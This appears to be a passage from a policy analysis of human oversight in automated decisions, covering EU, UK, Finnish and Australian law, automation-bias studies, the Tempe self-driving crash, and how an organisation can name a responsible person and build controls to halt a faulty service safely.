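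In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A separate regulation from the same package, which amends the AI Act, came into force in July 2026 but does not change Article 22. In autumn 2026 both Rijo and the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), still set out Article 22 with its original exceptions. Because the proposal keeps the word "solely", organisations would still have to check the human part in their decisions if the proposal became law.

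### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as health, reliability or performance at work.

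The British regime is otherwise more permissive than the EU's. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health. So failing the test does not usually make a British service unlawful, but the service must then provide those four safeguards.

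The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an opportunity that nobody uses would be enough to pass. HMRC's clerks would pass easily, since each of them could have declined to suspend a payment. Parliament used stricter wording for everyone else, which suggests that a formal chance to intervene is not enough for a benefits office or an employer.

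The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. It says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will contribute to a statutory code of practice. In November the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on the contents page of *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

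The ICO has already applied the test to recruitment. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. People who designed or configured the software do not count, because they finished their work before anyone applied and cannot change a particular applicant's result.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions. Typically, the software scored each applicant, and a manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who would go forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the low scorers' scores or answers. In one case study, a manager has been trained to assess everyone, but reviews the candidates marked green, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before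 rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button, but accepts that the green candidates got a human decision. It therefore expects employers either to have meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to provide the legal safeguards.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the ICO that the rules leave a loophole, because a human can press a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. The ICO's reading of the rules seems to close that loophole on paper, but the objection is stronger when applied to enforcement. Each organisation first assesses its own process, and most employers in the ICO's study had assessed themselves too generously.

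### A letter that was not a decision

European and British data protection law gives people more protection when no human took part in a decision. In the Australian case of *Pintarich*, a taxpayer instead lost the benefit of a letter he had relied on because of the lack of human thought behind it. Huggins (2018) describes the case in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*. In November 2014 Mr Pintarich owed the tax office A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An authorised officer typed some information into a template, which produced a letter offering to accept A$839,115.43, a figure described as including interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid. In 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest and asked for more money.

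Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. On a natural reading, the letter said that the payment would settle both tax and interest. But the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision about it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and thought the situation unlikely to arise often.

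Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that complex decisions made without human mental processes were quickly becoming ordinary. He also found it artificial that the tax office could treat the payment arrangement in the letter as binding and disregard the rest. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

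The dissent seems to fit automated services better, because a person who receives an official letter cannot know what its sender was thinking. But the majority's rule could sometimes help a claimant, since someone who loses a benefit through a letter that no official considered could argue that nobody had validly refused the benefit. A deeming clause like Australia's for social security removes both that argument and the one that defeated Mr Pintarich. Without such a clause, an office that sends unread letters cannot be sure which of them contain decisions.

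### Questions to ask about a reviewer

A reviewer's answers must be able to change the result. In Chiodo and colleagues' formal model, a question that software puts to a human is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. A reviewer who answers twenty questions has no influence if every path ends in the same refusal. Beyond this minimum, the legal tests suggest five questions about a reviewer's actual work.

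| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the reviewer have evidence besides the software's output? | The screens and documents the reviewer could open, and whether any held information the software had not used |
| Was there enough time? | Cases and working hours per reviewer, set against the time a full review takes |
| Did the reviewer have the skill? | Training, experience and results on cases with a known answer |
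| Was the reviewer free to disagree? | Staff targets, extra approvals needed for an override, and what happened to people who overrode |
| Do the records show disagreement? | How often each reviewer changed a recommendation, and the reasons given |

HMRC's process does badly on evidence and skill, because temporary staff suspended payments without the payroll check. Even a clerk with unlimited time and complete freedom to disagree would have had little evidence for doing so.

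Records of disagreement are harder to interpret. Reviewers may agree with 99% of recommendations because the software is very good or because they have stopped reading. The ICO advised in 2019 that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's warning that these reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO added that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It is more informative to check whether reviewers disagree more often when the software gets worse.

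Outsiders can learn less from formal procedures than it appears. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that a regulator can see that somebody was assigned and trained, but cannot easily check whether that person could overturn a wrong result. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation seems right. He reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not remove a system from the high-risk class.

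### Staff targets and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Staff may have good evidence and plenty of time and still be afraid to use their judgement. This is part of the dispute over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, which used it to help manage Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance.

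The estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool's estimates to cut off care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on how often patients won when they appealed a denial. Even if that figure is accurate for appeals, the error rate across all denials could be lower, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Only about 0.2% of policyholders do, according to the complaint.

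Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, drawing on internal documents and former employees, reported that naviHealth told its staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. On a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, a case manager could still have extended one patient's stay, but only by shortening another's.

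UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says its physicians make the adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith to proceed. Members had been told in their plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can try to prove that software made them instead. The judge made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool, how accurate it was or whether the targets existed.

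In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported, based on documents from insurers, that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process during those years, but the figures cannot show how much of the increase, if any, was due to nH Predict.

If the plaintiffs prove the targets, a physician's signature on each denial would be weak evidence of independent judgement. The court would need to know what the physicians read, how long they spent and how often they departed from the estimate.

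### What experiments on reviewers have found

Court cases rarely establish what reviewers would have done without the software. Experiments can establish this because the researchers know the right answer and can change what reviewers see.

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians judged from MRI scans whether each of 200 knee ligaments had ruptured. Each clinician worked both with and without AI assistance. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. But 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI were due to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

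Clinicians were wrong in 3.6% of the assisted diagnoses, and the AI had misled them in 45.5% of those errors, or about 16 of every 1,000 diagnoses. The overall number of mistakes fell by about 92 per 1,000, so quoting the 45.5% alone, as reports often do, makes the AI sound harmful. The study is good evidence for using the AI, but it gives little reason to expect that a clinician will catch the AI's mistakes. It also identified a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

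Training does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, and they worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout. For the other, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors could not examine the patient or order another test.

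*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with no career at stake, so the figure may not apply to professional recruiters. But the experiment is relevant to the ICO's concern about managers and scores, because a person formally made each choice.

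*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which human judgement did add something. The experiment compared ways of dividing the work between people and an AI system. The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so asking them to check everything would have wasted much of their time. The gain came from choosing which cases people would decide, and showing them the prediction added almost nothing.

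This arrangement is hard to copy in a benefits office. It works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a faulty update can leave software confident in wrong answers. HMRC's travel data did not show that a family had cancelled its flight.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that governments rely on human review far too readily. He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials must be free to override the software, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green says they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the research he surveys suggests that people mostly cannot. They struggle to judge how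 accurate an algorithm is, and they often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

Green also argues that human oversight policies do harm. Promising oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, and front-line reviewers can then be blamed for a tool they had little power over. He would shift the burden of proof to agencies, requiring them to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their reviewers can do what is expected of them before they use it. The public could then examine that case and reject it.

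The strongest reply comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied staff doing their ordinary jobs at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. This held even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could probably distinguish these cases because they had other information about the family and the call.

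*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experimental studies, helps to reconcile this with Green's evidence. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed the people. So a reviewer is most likely to help if she has information the software lacks, as HMRC's experienced staff did when they checked payroll records in the pilot.

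The Allegheny study therefore refutes the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not Green's proposal about the burden of proof. An agency cannot assume that its staff will perform like the hotline workers. It needs evidence about its own reviewers, its software and the information the reviewers see, and it can get some of that evidence by planting known errors among their cases.

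### How much time the benefits office has

Each week, the invented benefits office processes 10,000 claims and has 500 hours of reviewers' time. If reviewers look at every claim, they have 3 minutes for each, but a full review takes 15. To review every claim fully, the office would need 2,500 hours a week, five times what it has.

A reviewer with 3 minutes can open the file and read the recommendation, but she probably cannot check it against payslips, phone the claimant or recalculate the payment. The office could truthfully report that a human had looked at every decision, even though nearly all of those reviews would be like the ICO manager's glance at the red candidates.

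If the reviewers concentrate on the 1,500 recommendations to refuse or reduce a benefit, the time available rises to 20 minutes per case. Full reviews of all 1,500 take 375 hours, which leaves 125 hours for other work. The recruiting managers did the opposite and gave their attention to the people the software favoured.

The change would add legal duties, because the software alone would now decide the other 8,500 claims. The British rule for organisations of this kind covers any decision with a legal effect, including a favourable one, so the office would have to give those claimants information and a way to contest the result. Under the EU's rule, it would also need a law authorising the automated decisions. The change still seems worthwhile, because the office's 3-minute reviews of those claims were not meaningful.

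In a real office, some favourable decisions would also be wrong. Software may award a claimant £60 a week when the law provides £80, and nobody would flag that as a refusal. The office can use the 125 spare hours to fully review about 6% of favourable decisions, 500 in total, chosen at random. These reviews will miss most individual mistakes, but they can reveal a common fault.

The weekly figures also help in interpreting how often reviewers disagree with the system. Suppose reviewers have been approving every recommendation, so the 100 wrong decisions in a normal week began as 100 wrong recommendations. Reviewers who caught all of them would reject one adverse recommendation in 15. After the faulty update there are 300 wrong recommendations, and reviewers who caught all of those would reject one in five. If the office's records show almost no disagreement in either week, its reviewers are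 not working as a check.

The arrangement works only while there are no more than 2,000 adverse recommendations a week, because 500 hours is enough time for only 2,000 full reviews. If an update raised the number to 3,000, reviewers would have 10 minutes per case, just when the recommendations had become less reliable. The office would then need more reviewers or fewer automated recommendations, and an individual reviewer usually cannot arrange either.

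## Naming a responsible person and giving that person matching authority

If adverse recommendations double in a week, the responsible person has to find more reviewers or switch off some of the automation. An organisation can name this person in an afternoon, but making sure they can do what the role demands takes much longer. If the organisation skips that step, the person's main function is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

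American aviation law clearly states the principle that a duty should come with the power to fulfil it. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft and is also "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

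Even in aviation, the regulations often do not settle who is in command when more than one pilot is in the cockpit, as Speciale and Venhuizen point out in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*. The question may be harder to settle for an automated service, which can have dozens of people operating it. A pilot also has a strong personal reason to end a dangerous flight. The manager of a benefits service has less reason to stop a faulty system, because the manager's salary continues even if claimants go unpaid.

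### Finland's objection to responsibility in name only

In 2019 the Finnish government proposed that one senior official be held responsible for automated decisions at its immigration service. The proposal closely resembled Australia's deeming clause, and a parliamentary committee objected to it.

Under section 118 of Finland's constitution, officials answer personally for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone harmed by an unlawful act can seek damages and ask that the official be punished. This works well enough when an official signs each decision. But the tax administration was issuing at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year and the transport agency nearly 13 million, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that led to the present law.

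The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, had considered two versions of the immigration proposal. The first relied for accountability on the experts who wrote the software's rules, since they were officials and could change a rule that had produced a bad decision. The committee found this too indirect. The second made the agency's director general responsible by statute. The committee called this artificial, because it was unclear which official acts the director general would really be responsible for when software decided cases without direct human control.

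Two other watchdogs examined services that were already running. The tax administration had "process owners", managers in charge of matters such as planning and working instructions. A deputy parliamentary ombudsman found their role too general to make them liable, either criminally or for damages, and held the automated procedure unlawful. Kela, the national social insurance institution, said its project documents always identified the unit and employee responsible. The Chancellor of Justice answered that the chain from one employee's act to the harm could become so long that assigning responsibility would be practically impossible.

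The head of an agency was too removed from the software to be treated as the author of each decision, and the people who built the software were too removed from the decisions themselves. The Finnish Government's bill therefore made individuals responsible for particular tasks, such as checking the rules and monitoring the results, instead of seeking an author for each decision. It treated these tasks as the official acts for which they answer.

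### What the Finnish law requires

Parliament passed the legislation in February 2023 and it took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for existing services to comply. An agency may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made the judgements it needs. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance. *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* (Vainio and Helin, 2023), written by two ministry officials, gives assessing someone's personal situation as an example of individual judgement. It adds that in practice the test excludes AI techniques that learn. Traficom, the transport agency, says it does not use learning AI for these decisions.

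In Finland, people must be able to ask the agency for a free review of a decision made by software, unless the software granted their request and nobody else was affected. Software normally may not decide the review. Since January 2024, a special rule has let Finnish Customs use software to grant some review requests, but only an official can refuse one. The final text in the Finnish Parliament's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd* requires the decision letter to disclose the automation and tell the recipient where to find the agency's approval for it.

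These limits make it easier to hold people responsible, because one person can check a rule that another wrote. But the limits cover only decisions that no human checks and approves. At PRH, the patent and registration office, software also drafts decisions that an officer verifies and finalises, and the office does not count these as automated. The Finnish rules would probably not have covered HMRC's suspensions either, since clerks made them by hand.

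*Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), an amending act in Finlex, Finland's official legal database, sets the agency's duties for decisions that do fall under the law. It divides the work as follows.

| Stage | What the agency must have | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Documents that can show the rules are lawful, including how the service avoids discrimination, investigates a case and gives reasons | The approver, who checks that the content is lawful and whose name goes on the document |
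| Testing | Evidence that the service matches those documents, before launch and whenever it changes | A named person for quality assurance |
| Launch | A published deployment decision with its legal grounds, supporting documents and planned start date | The decision-maker, whom the document identifies |
| Running | Checks on the results, and a record of each error, its effects and the remedy | A named person for quality control and errors |

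The agency must make a new deployment decision if a change requires it to reassess the grounds for the old one. Under such a rule, moving the payroll check at HMRC would probably have needed somebody's signature. The agency must also be able to show for at least five years which rules decided a particular case and where a human took part. That record makes it possible to find everyone a faulty rule affected.

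The reform has weaknesses. Vainio and Helin note that the approver may be a committee, which could bring back the problem of many hands. *Empowering Citizens*, a University of Helsinki release, reports criticism from the researchers Koulu and Esko that the government drafted the reform on the administration's terms. The release also describes individuals as having become quality controllers. People who don't notice that a decision is wrong won't ask for a review, so catching those errors depends largely on the agency's own checks.

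The larger gap is that the act does not expressly empower the person named for errors to halt the service. An agency that discovers an error that could affect the content of decisions must start correcting it without delay. Vainio and Helin mention interrupting the procedure as one response to missing or faulty data, so a stop is clearly possible. But an agency could still comply by naming a junior official who has to ask a director before switching anything off.

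### The AI Act's requirement of authority

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A reviewer who needs her manager's signature for every override probably lacks authority, and she lacks support if she has 3 minutes for a 15-minute review.

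However, overseeing a system may be a much smaller job than being responsible for a service. The article leaves unclear whether the overseer needs authority over one result or the whole system, and it does not require the deployer to publish anyone's name. Fines under the Act apply mainly to organisations.

The Finnish and European rules also apply to largely different software. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which is the only kind of software Finland allows to decide a case without human approval. A Finnish agency could therefore have to fill the full set of named roles for a simple calculation, but have only the AI Act's duties for a learning system that advises its staff. The learning system is harder to supervise, so it seems to need the named roles more than the calculation does.

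### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

The phrase "moral crumple zone" comes from Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had only limited control.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish thinks the attention paid to their mistakes obscured automation's role, since pilots who rarely fly by hand lose practice at it. A pilot's legal authority over an aircraft is less useful if automation has left the pilot unprepared to use it.

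She claims that the nearest human gets the blame and that this human had little control. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 fits the first claim better than the second. A self-driving Uber test car hit Ms Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

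The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Ms Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

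The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car took any emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The warning to Ms Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

That left Ms Vasquez as the only safeguard that could still have worked. She had a brake pedal, but until about a second before the crash she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Ms Herzberg or hit her less hard. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

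They also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. It did too little to counter the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

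In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Ms Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Ms Vasquez deserved some of the blame. Unlike HMRC's clerks, she had a clear duty, the means to carry it out and, had she been watching, probably enough time. But she could not put a second operator back in the car, turn on Volvo's braking or remove the delay. Other people at Uber controlled those things, and no criminal court examined their choices. It would have been fairer to hold her responsible for watching the road and a named executive responsible for deciding that one operator was enough.

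### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility before any accident happens. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the authorised self-driving entity, which must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. The regulator can fine the company, order it to put matters right, or suspend its authorisation.

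The user-in-charge is still responsible for things such as insurance, and must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". A car qualifies only if its user can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. A user who does not take over in that time loses the immunity. The user therefore becomes responsible for the driving only after a real chance to take control, which a warning 0.2 seconds before a collision would not provide.

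The Act would not have protected Ms Vasquez, since Uber was testing an unfinished system that depended on her supervision. It also does not remove individual liability inside a company. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime, and prosecutors can charge the person the company nominated to answer for that information. That person has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. The government said in 2025 that it planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not tested it yet.

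A benefits office could apply this idea. If its reviewers have neither the evidence nor the time to catch a fault, its rules can free them from blame for missing it and make whoever decides how the service runs responsible for catching it.

### Whether to punish individuals

Finland went further towards individual liability than most countries. It exempted public bodies from GDPR fines and relied on officials' personal liability instead. TemaNord (2024), a publication of the Nordic Council of Ministers, reports criticism that this approach depends too heavily on individual officials.

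Research on accidents supports that criticism. People who fear punishment have a reason to conceal their mistakes, and an organisation cannot repair a fault that nobody reports. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, argues in *Just Culture* that prosecutions also put the blame for accidents with many causes on one or two people. *Risk, trust, and safety culture in U.K. train operating companies* (Jeffcott, Weyman and colleagues, 2006) presents data suggesting that a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors. The data show how staff felt about reporting, which is weaker evidence than a count of unreported incidents. The problem could easily be worse in an automated service, because an official who realises that she misread the law when she wrote a rule may be the only person who knows about the error for months.

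The case for personal sanctions is strongest where people already know about the problem. Officials received legal advice in 2014 that the method behind Robodebt would need a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one. Better error reporting would not have been enough to stop it. Fining the department would have moved money from one public account to another, but a senior official who expects to answer personally has a reason to stop and question the scheme. British financial regulators have used this pressure, fining a bank executive over the failure of a supplier's system.

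Rules can protect people who report mistakes and still punish those who knowingly continue making them. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents takes roughly this approach. It protects staff who report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Finnish law also limits officials' liability. As the Finnish Government explains, an official commits the relevant offence only by breaching a duty deliberately or negligently, and a breach that is minor overall is not an offence. The public body is primarily liable for damages, and the victim does not have to identify the person at fault. The official owes nothing for slight negligence.

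Even so, ordinary negligence can be enough for a charge. The law requires agencies to document every error that could affect a decision, and Vainio and Helin say that one purpose of that record is to allocate official liability. An official who documents her own carelessness may therefore be creating evidence against herself. Finland could reduce this risk by protecting prompt reports, as aviation does, and punishing only people who conceal or ignore an error.

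### What goes into a mandate

A mandate is the document in which the head of an organisation gives the responsible person the job and the powers that go with it. For the invented benefits office, it might contain the following.

| Part | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | All software that prepares, recommends, makes or carries out decisions on claims, including its updates and any data from other agencies |
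| Stop | She may halt all or part of the service immediately, without asking anyone |
| Correct | She may change a wrong decision and order payment of what the claimant is owed |
| Repair | She may withdraw an update, order a search for affected cases and reopen them without waiting for complaints |
| Budget | She may spend up to 1,125 extra hours of reviewers' time on one incident |
| Evidence | She can see case files, logs, test results, complaints and override rates, and any member of staff may contact her directly |
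| Deputy | A named deputy holds the same powers whenever she is unavailable |
| Protection | Nobody may penalise her for a stop that was reasonable on the evidence she had |

In a public body, some of these powers must come from legislation. An office cannot authorise someone to change a decision if the statute reserves that power for someone else, and nobody can use the power to stop to withhold money the law requires the office to pay. The mandate should therefore identify the legal basis for each power. It also needs a rule for disagreements. The chief executive may overrule the responsible person, but should do so in writing and then answer for the consequences.

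The named person's responsibility and authority have to cover the data and the order of the checks as well as the software. At HMRC, a person responsible only for "the system" might have had no say over the Home Office's travel records or the timing of the payroll check.

The budget matters because repair takes staff time. Suppose the faulty update runs for four weeks before anyone notices, and by then the office has issued 6,000 refusals and reductions. Reviewing them all in full would take 1,500 hours. The reviewers have only 125 hours a week to spare after their ordinary work, so they would need 12 weeks. Another 375 hours a week would cut that to three weeks and use exactly the 1,125 extra hours in the mandate. If the responsible person had to apply for the money for those hours after discovering the fault, claimants would wait for the approval as well as the review.

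The responsible person has to be able to get evidence without the cooperation of every manager in between. At New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, senior leaders learned of the full problem with pensioners' payments 15 weeks after a staff member queried it. A direct line to the responsible person might have shortened that delay considerably, and it would have left a record of when that person knew.

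Faults can occur outside office hours, so a deputy must be able to act alone. But if two people hold the same power at the same time, each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. Speciale and Venhuizen found this uncertainty in the cockpit. A rota that shows who is in charge at each hour solves this with little effort.

Protection for someone who makes an unnecessary stop is probably the easiest part to leave out. Suppose refusals rise suddenly and the responsible person pauses all adverse decisions for two working days. If the software was working properly, about 600 people have waited two days longer for an answer. If the update was faulty, the pause has held back about 120 wrong decisions. She cannot know which it is when she decides. If the office punishes her for a false alarm, she will wait for more certainty next time, and each week of waiting during a real fault produces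 another 300 wrong decisions. She should still have to explain the stop in a written report, modelled on the pilot's, that sets out what she knew when she made it. Her superiors should judge her on what she knew then.

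## Building the means to stop a service safely

The mandate lets the responsible person halt the service immediately, but she cannot use that power if the software has no control for halting it. She also needs to know whether a sudden halt would hurt more claimants than the fault does. That depends on where she halts the service, what keeps running afterwards, and how the office will decide claims in the meantime.

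### Five places to interrupt a service

In the invented benefits office, new claims enter a queue. A model recommends a result for each claim, and a second program turns the recommendation into a decision on the claimant's file. That program has accounts and permissions, as a member of staff would, so it can reach the systems that send out money and letters every night. The office can interrupt the service at any of these stages, but part of the process will continue whichever stage it chooses.

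| Where the office interrupts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Claims no longer enter the automated process | Claims already inside go on to a decision, and earlier suspensions stay in force |
| The model's output | New recommendations | The second program works through the recommendations it already has |
| The program that acts on the output | New decisions on files | Recommendations pile up, and decisions already on file go out that night |
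| The program's accounts and permissions | Changes to files and new payment orders | The program still runs and may retry, and other systems carry out orders they have already accepted |
| Outgoing payments and letters | Anything new reaching claimants | Decisions build up on file, and people who are owed money go without it |

In October 2025 HMRC stopped only new cases. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to halt an AI agent, from the model down to the electricity supply, and argues that no single one stops everything. Halting an agent at any of these places does not recall letters already sent.

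Holding the outgoing letters and payments protects claimants fastest, because it also catches decisions already in the queue. But it holds back correct payments along with wrong refusals unless the office can tell them apart. The office should probably hold refusals and reductions first, then pause the program that makes decisions, and only then look for the fault.

A stop can only be as narrow as the organisation's records allow. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, a benefits office that does not record which software version produced each recommendation would have to hold every claim after a faulty update, because it could not tell which ones were affected.

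### The AI Act's "safe state"

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official text with the amendments of July 2026, sets the rule on human oversight. Paragraph 4(e) calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". Paragraph 4(d) separately covers disregarding or reversing a single output, so a button that only rejects one recommendation would not satisfy 4(e). Both paragraphs apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to argue about what a particular system needs.

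These duties do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has moved it to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems in areas that the Act lists, such as public benefits and recruitment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI agent in neither category may not count as high-risk, and Article 14 would then not apply to it.

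The Act does not define a safe state. Perez adds that it does not explain how a system should reach one, in what order its parts should stop, or what records must survive. A useful working definition is the condition in which a stopped service does no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. That condition depends on the decision. If the software has proposed to reduce somebody's benefit, the safe state is to keep paying the old amount. A new claimant has no old amount, so the claim has to wait in a queue that preserves its original date, and even then the claimant may run out of money while waiting.

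Deadlines need particular care. If an office with annual checks like New Zealand's halted the software that reads the forms but kept the deadlines in force, the halt itself would cut people off.

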